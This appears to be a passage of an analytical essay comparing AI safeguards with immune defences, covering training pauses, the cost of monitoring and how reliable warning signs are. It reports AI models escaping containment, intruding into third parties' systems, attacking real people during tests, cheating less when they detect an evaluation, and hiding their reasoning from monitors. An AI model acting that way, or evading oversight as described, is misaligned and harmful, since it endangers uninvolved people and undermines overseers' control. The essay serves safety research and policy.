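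In August, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that it could continue without a similar pause as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Three months later, Anthropic announced its own delay.

### A delay without an incident

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in November that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. The delay lasts at least six weeks, from November to January, and gives Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay.

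| | OpenAI, summer 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Attack on Hugging Face and a possible Critical capability | A model reached the internet | A higher standard for the next model |
| Main work stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models for release | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Pretraining of the next model |
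| Length | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | 11 days | At least six weeks |

The longest delay, of six weeks, may have had the least effect on the pace of AI. Using a model, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7% of its length, because Anthropic's other research continues (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is moving many researchers from improving capabilities to safety work, which could also slow progress.

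The delay may have been useful despite this estimate. Anthropic mainly wanted better protection in place before the next model existed, and the delay allowed six weeks of security work. Whether that was enough depends on how much the safeguards improved, which a forecast of capabilities can't measure.

Amodei also proposed that whenever a company trains a model that advances the frontier, it should wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to help develop more capable ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Unlike a one-time postponement of a training run, this delay can slow every generation of models.

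| Measure | Modelled delay to full automation of AI research | Modelled delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model of AI progress to estimate that the shorter wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates rely on the same model of AI progress, so their agreement adds little confidence.

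### Where the time goes

Before an escalating safeguard takes effect, somebody has to notice the problem, decide what to do, build any safeguard that does not exist yet and enforce the decision, and each step can add to the delay. After an incident, enforcement usually comes before building, because stopping the model is the first priority.

In the September escape, detecting the problem took much less time than stopping it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

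| Part of the delay | What happened in September | What preparation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Up to 15 minutes | Monitor all work continuously |
| Deciding | 3 minutes to acknowledge the alert, but no stop | Agree in advance to stop unless the alert proves false |
| Enforcing | About two and a half hours, after the automatic stop failed | Build and rehearse a reliable way to stop |
| Building | About 11 days before work resumed | Develop and test safeguards before they are needed |

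Stopping the model took about 168 minutes, roughly 90% of it after a person knew about the alert. Staff may have spent some of that time deciding what to do rather than dealing with the failed shutdown. OpenAI had already announced a rule in August that staff should pause the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that one of its most serious alerts was false. Following that rule would have ended the run about two hours sooner, even without an automatic stop.

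The wider pause also took longer to arrange. OpenAI says it ran from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the decision came within hours of a disclosure on 25 September. If Condon's timing is right, other frontier models may have kept training for several days after the escape.

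OpenAI has since shortened the enforcement step. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the new arrangements, and EconoTimes gives the details. A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Work now pauses automatically if a model reaches the internet. Output also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable, so a broken control system causes an unnecessary pause instead of an uncontrolled run.

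If both the automatic pause and the 35-second stop had worked in September, the model would have run for less than 16 minutes after its escape instead of 168. Detecting the problem would have taken nearly all of that time, so an even faster stop would hardly help. Detection can also take far longer than 15 minutes. In June, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site, and the authorities heard about it only in September. Slow detection, slow reporting or both could explain the delay.

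Preparation can shorten all four parts, but not equally. Companies can write decision rules and test shutdown systems long before an incident. *Deployment corrections* (2023) argued for such contingency plans in case dangerous models get past pre-release checks. Companies can also start building safeguards early if they know roughly what they will need, as with ASL-3. This resembles priming in plants. Problems that nobody has thought to look for are the hardest to prepare for.

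Frequent incidents weaken the case for relying on pauses. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which the state says the company's agents escaped testing environments. Pausing for 11 days after each would have taken more than two years. OpenAI now trains research models without live internet access, monitors all their activity and requires a safety review before a model moves to its next stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. These safeguards are always on, so they use resources even when there is no incident. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored.

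### Waiting for evidence or acting before it

The best argument for waiting to add safeguards is that developers don't know in advance which ones they will need. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a trial in which staff had limited access to a model that could work on one task for a long time. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved its training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Delaying the trial further might have achieved little, because the company did not yet know what to fix. However, limited use is a safe way to learn only if the first failure does little harm and somebody notices it.

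Acting early is better when safeguards take a long time to build or the harm can't be undone, as when a model's weights are stolen. Suppose that starting to build a safeguard one month earlier costs 1 unit and, if the dangerous capability appears, saves a month of exposure or paused work worth 20 units. The earlier start is worthwhile if the chance that the safeguard will be needed is above 1/20, or 5%. If a safeguard designed that early has only a 50% chance of suiting the real problem, the threshold doubles to 10%. Starting a six-month job more than six months ahead saves nothing extra.

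Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* argues that a full pause is infeasible, would forgo great benefits and might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. Amodei considers losing even six weeks a substantial sacrifice, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The US government shows little sign of making everyone share that sacrifice. Condon reports that President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

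Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to seek an international agreement, and resume slowly only if China refused one. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing down slightly while driving through thick fog near a cliff, when the only safe choice is to stop.

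Much of this disagreement is about how long the safeguards will take to build. Amodei believes that careful choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's best practices far from adequate for superintelligence. Lifland expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development. A delay of weeks or months could be enough if the missing safeguards are mostly known security measures, but a company that waits for a clear warning will almost certainly start too late if they depend on research that nobody knows how to do yet.

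## How far the biology applies to AI safeguards

The cost comparison between permanent and switched-on defences applies wherever a defence has a running cost, attacks arrive at some rate, and the trigger may be late or wrong. It therefore applies to AI safeguards, as it would to burglar alarms, but this is not evidence that AI systems resemble organisms. Biology does provide evidence that these quantities shape real defences. For example, fruit flies that were exposed to wasps in every generation evolved to keep part of their immune response on all the time.

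| Quantity | In an organism | In an AI safeguard | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep of the trigger | Receptors and signalling proteins | Classifiers, staff, stored traffic | Well |
| Delay | Hours or days in which a parasite multiplies | A few words of an answer, or months while a company builds a safeguard | Well |
| Misses and false alarms | Undetected parasites, autoimmune disease | Successful jailbreaks, refusals of harmless requests | Well |
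| Frequency of attack | Depends mostly on the surroundings | Depends on what counts as one period | Fairly well |
| Loss from an unchecked attack | Mostly the host's own offspring | Mostly other people's loss | Badly |

How common attacks are depends on whether they are counted per request or across the whole service. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, any single request is unlikely to be an attack, which favours keeping the compute-heavy check for suspicious cases. But a service with a million requests a day receives 1,000 harmful ones, so somebody is nearly always attacking it, which favours a permanent sensor. Anthropic's two-stage screening uses both. The frequency of dangerous new capabilities is most naturally counted per model, and companies have built too few models to estimate it.

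### Earlier comparisons with immunity

Several writers have modelled AI safeguards on the immune system, mostly to propose designs rather than to compare costs. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) starts from innate immunity, the fast, inborn kind that recognises features common to many microbes. The AI counterpart is a set of simple filters that reject obvious attacks before a model uses computing power on them. The counterpart of inflammation is a heightened state in which a detected attack alerts the monitoring systems and activates further checks.

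*Test-Time Immunization* (2025) adds a memory. A detector checks every request for jailbreaks, which slows harmless requests only slightly. When it finds one, the system stores the prompt with a refusal and trains the model further on these stored pairs. This is close to priming in beetles. It relies heavily on the detector, because the system learns nothing from an attack that the detector misses, and a false alarm would presumably train the model to refuse something harmless.

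*Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness* (2025) compares autoimmune disease to false alarms in a system that quarantines suspicious training data. A very strict threshold catches nearly all sabotage but can deprive the model of examples it needs, while a lax one lets sabotage through.

Reis and La Cava (2025) make the broadest comparison in *Towards Integrated Alignment*, matching a dozen features of immune systems with features of AI alignment. For example, the body destroys immune cells that react too strongly to its own tissue. Reis and La Cava want developers to turn down oversensitive detectors in a similar way, because people who see too many false alarms stop paying attention. They concede that fundamental differences limit any such analogy, and that running several detectors uses more computing and produces more false alarms. If ten independent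 detectors each flag 1% of harmless requests, and one alarm is enough to block a request, the system will block almost 10% of harmless requests.

*Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) separates an AI agent's values from its defences. An attacker can still corrupt the memory of an agent with good values, and a well-defended agent with bad values may put its own survival ahead of human welfare. The second case is a problem for the whole metaphor, because an immune system protects the body it belongs to, whereas many AI safeguards protect people from the system they belong to.

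*Challenges in cybersecurity* (2021) discusses costs more fully and argues that the resources put into a defence should ideally match the risk. Natural selection achieves this only roughly. Immune systems may respond too little to a new pathogen, or so strongly that the response does more damage than the pathogen would. Selection fitted them to past threats, so they may be a poor guide for AI developers when each new model can do things that no earlier model could.

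### Learning from failures

Natural selection improves defences through the deaths of poorly defended individuals. The fruit flies became resistant to wasps only because, in each generation, the larvae that failed to kill the wasp's egg died without reproducing. A species can survive these losses because other individuals live and reproduce.

Some AI failures may leave nobody able to try again. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) calls them "one-way doors", and its examples include runaway automation and autonomous agents that act without alignment. Even a small monthly risk of such a failure adds up over decades. If a safeguard leaves a 0.1% chance of an irreversible failure each month, the chance of avoiding one is 89% over ten years but only 55% over fifty. Cutting the monthly risk to 0.01% raises those figures to 99% and 94%.

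The immune models closest to the problem of AI safeguards are those of Mayer and colleagues, which judge defences by long-run growth. A population in these models can recover from a bad generation, but not from losing everything. Taken literally, this measure would justify any expense to avoid even the slightest chance of total loss. That is useless as advice, because money spent on one precaution can't be spent on another. The models also allow a population to hedge its bets by leaving some members undefended, but there is only one humanity, so it can't hedge in this way.

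Developers have some advantages over natural selection. Researchers could attack Anthropic's classifiers hundreds of thousands of times without harming anyone, then change them deliberately instead of waiting for a useful mutation to arise by chance. This works well for jailbreaks, because an attempt in a test looks much like one in real use, but less well for kinds of failure that nobody has seen. The safeguards are also new. In the discussion of *innate immunity*, a LessWrong forum essay, one participant suggests that a language model's closest equivalent to an immune system is its training to refuse, a fairly light layer with a far shorter history of testing than human immunity.

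### When the loss is very large

The cost formula gives a first idea of what high stakes do to the choice between an always-on and an escalating safeguard. With the earlier error-prone trigger (10% misses, 2% false alarms) and a loss of 100 from an unchecked attack, the switching point was 6.1%. If the loss is 10,000 and everything else stays the same, it is

p* = 1.7 / (18 + 0.1 × 10,000 − 0.1) = 0.17%

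or about one period in 600. Almost all of the change comes from the missed attacks, each of which now costs 10,000.

This looks like a strong argument for always-on safeguards wherever a failure would be catastrophic. But the formula assumes that the always-on safeguard never fails, and the classifiers that Anthropic runs on all traffic do sometimes fail. Let n be the share of attacks that the always-on safeguard misses, and m, as before, the share that the escalating one misses. The switching point becomes

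p* = (c − s − fi) / [(1 − m)(i + d) + (m − n)D − fi]

If both miss 10%, m − n is zero and the size of the loss, D, no longer affects the switching point. The switching point goes back up to 1.7/17.9, or about 9.5%.

| Attacks the always-on safeguard misses | Always-on is cheaper when attacks come in more than |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17% of periods |
| 5% | 0.33% |
| 9% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 11% | Never |

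With a loss this large, a difference of one percentage point in the miss rate matters more than the upkeep, the delay and the false alarms combined, so the better safeguard is the one that misses fewer attacks. That may not be the one that is always on. A check that runs on every request has to use little compute and give few false alarms, which may force it to let more attacks through. A triggered check can use more compute, but it runs only on the requests that the trigger flags. If the trigger catches 95% of attacks and the check detects 98% of those, the two together still miss about 7%.

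A developer can also use both safeguards. If their mistakes are independent and each misses 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both. With the same invented costs, using both costs less than using either alone once attacks come in more than about one period in 460. If both tend to miss the same attacks, the second safeguard adds upkeep and little protection. Reis and La Cava illustrate this with a cleaner who switches on the ceiling light, which sends most of the insects under the sofas, and then removes the ones still in view. A health inspector who relies on the same light finds no insects. Reis and La Cava recommend checking a model with different methods from those used to align it.

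Even independent layers of defence eventually stop being worth their cost. *The number of immune defense and counter-defense systems* (2025) simulates bacteria that add layers of defence while viruses add ways around them. Costs limited the arms race to four layers when the total cost was the sum of each layer's cost, and to six when the total rose less steeply. Fewer layers lasted when defence cost the bacteria more than getting around it cost the viruses. This is discouraging for AI developers, because someone who finds a jailbreak can share it at almost no cost. However, jailbreaks that make a model less capable do have some cost for the attacker.

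### Who pays

Biologists can subtract the harm done by an immune response from the harm done by an infection because they can measure both in lost offspring. The effects of an AI safeguard have no common unit. The developer pays for the computing, a doctor doesn't get an answer about a rare disease, and a stranger is a little less likely to die in an attack with a biological weapon. Somebody has to decide how many blocked questions that reduction in risk is worth, and people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about this.

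These harms also fall on different parties. Most of the harm from an infection falls on the host, although infected hosts also infect others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models, during security tests, broke into real systems belonging to third parties. Anthropic had to investigate and explain the incidents, but the intrusions were into other organisations' systems.

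Suppose a developer bears 1% of a loss of 10,000 and all the other costs in the formula. It then counts a loss of only 100, which raises its switching point from attacks in one period in 600 to attacks in 6.1% of periods. Between those two rates, a perfect always-on safeguard costs less for society as a whole, but an escalating one costs the developer less. The gap is larger still when the choice is whether to have any safeguard. An escalating safeguard is worth having for society if attacks come in more than about one period in 30,000, but the developer would do without it until they came in one in 240.

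Lawsuits, regulation and loss of reputation make a developer bear more of the harm. If the developer's share rose from 1% to 10%, its switching point would fall from 6.1% to 1.4%. Public money is another remedy. In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) argues that companies racing for users put far more money into capability than into safety, and wants the US government to fund a "digital immune system". It would include a model that compares every DNA sequence ordered from an automated laboratory with known pathogens and halts production if it finds toxin genes.

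The problem could become worse if AI agents compete and multiply for their own benefit. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) simulated farms run by AI agents that grew hops or barley and had to trade to make beer. Each agent followed a short written constitution and decided how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in new farms. Generous agents expanded more slowly, and selfish ones soon replaced them. Immune defence also uses an animal's resources, but it protects that same animal. Gifts to humans did nothing for the agents' own population, so selection worked steadily against generosity.

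Sharing lasted longer among agents that refused to trade with selfish partners. It lasted longest among agents that shared, and refused selfish partners, only when enough others did the same. Chassang concludes that a principle can survive better if its holders relax it when conditions become unfavourable. Like an induced defence, this arrangement is conditional, but it depends on the number of allies rather than the presence of a threat. Anthropic's distinction between what it will do alone and what the whole industry should do seems to follow a similar logic.

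### Whether the warning signs can be trusted

An escalating safeguard works only as well as the sign that triggers it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes how monitoring can detect worrying behaviour and trigger automated safeguards or human review. One of the most useful signs is a model's written reasoning. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), this text can reveal a bad plan because some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, and because models often write it out even when they don't need to.

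A model's writing is a more reliable sign of a complicated plan if the model can't carry out the plan without writing it down than if it writes only out of habit, which can change. This has a close parallel in immunity. According to *innate immunity*, hosts can keep up with germs that evolve far faster partly because immune cells recognise features that a germ can hardly change, such as lipopolysaccharide, the bacterial molecule that researchers injected into bumblebees.

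AISI's recent tests suggest that models need to write out less of their working than before. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

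Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, though this need not change what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) highlights a narrower figure from Anthropic. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, internal signs linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic has published little about whether those choices made the model look safer than it is.

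A small experiment suggests that AI models sometimes cheat less when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task that tempts models to cheat, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one artificial task.

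A change of that size would seriously weaken a test as a trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but only 0.2% of tasks it recognises as tests. A test of 200 tasks would have an 87% chance of catching it at least once if it misbehaved at the real-world rate, but has only a 33% chance at the lower rate. Monitoring real use avoids part of this problem because it measures the behaviour that matters. Some always-on safeguards, such as cutting off a research model's internet access, need no warning sign, though OpenAI's escape in September happened through a gap in that kind of barrier.

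Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in July in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real, uninvolved people during one of AISI's security tests. When the researchers simulated the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe nothing is real. Warning signs in tests are therefore a good reason to tighten safeguards, though a lack of them is only a weak reason to relax safeguards.

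The people who search for signs can also miss them. Anthropic first looked through about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three of its four incidents. The search had overlooked some transcripts, and the fourth incident, from January, was found only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts with a first stage that used little computing power and passed 9.2 million to Claude for closer review. That search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

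### Parasites and models that escape detection

Parasites evolve to evade the receptors that detect them, and training can similarly lead a model to evade a monitor. Neither process requires an intention to deceive. A developer who rewards a model whenever the monitor finds nothing wrong rewards both good behaviour and bad behaviour that the monitor can't detect.

A model can adapt to a safeguard faster than a parasite adapts to its host, and it can do so with foresight. A parasite's lineage escapes through random mutation, usually after the host has killed many of its relatives. A model can infer from its instructions that it is probably being tested and change its behaviour within a single run, even if no earlier version has been caught. A model that detects a test may also have no harmful aim to hide, whereas a parasite lives at its host's expense.

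AI safeguards also differ from immune systems in their resources relative to the threat. Fruit of Preterition's *The Immune System as Anti-Optimizer*, by a writer who claims almost no knowledge of immunology, argues that a body holds out against faster-evolving microbes because it is vastly larger and more complex than they are. If so, AI monitors lack this advantage. A probe uses a tiny fraction of the computing power of the model it monitors, and according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another, which makes the two roughly equal at best. Cancer might be a closer biological parallel, because it arises inside the body and can exploit the mechanisms that normally restrain immune responses.

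However, a developer has powers over a model that no host has over a parasite. It can examine the model's internal activity, retrain it or shut it down, and choose which detectors to use in training. A host's receptors inevitably select for the parasites they miss, but a developer can keep one detector out of training and use it only to check the finished model, so training never directly rewards the model for getting past it. This helps only if that detector relies on different signs from the ones used in training, and if the developer doesn't keep adjusting the model until it passes.
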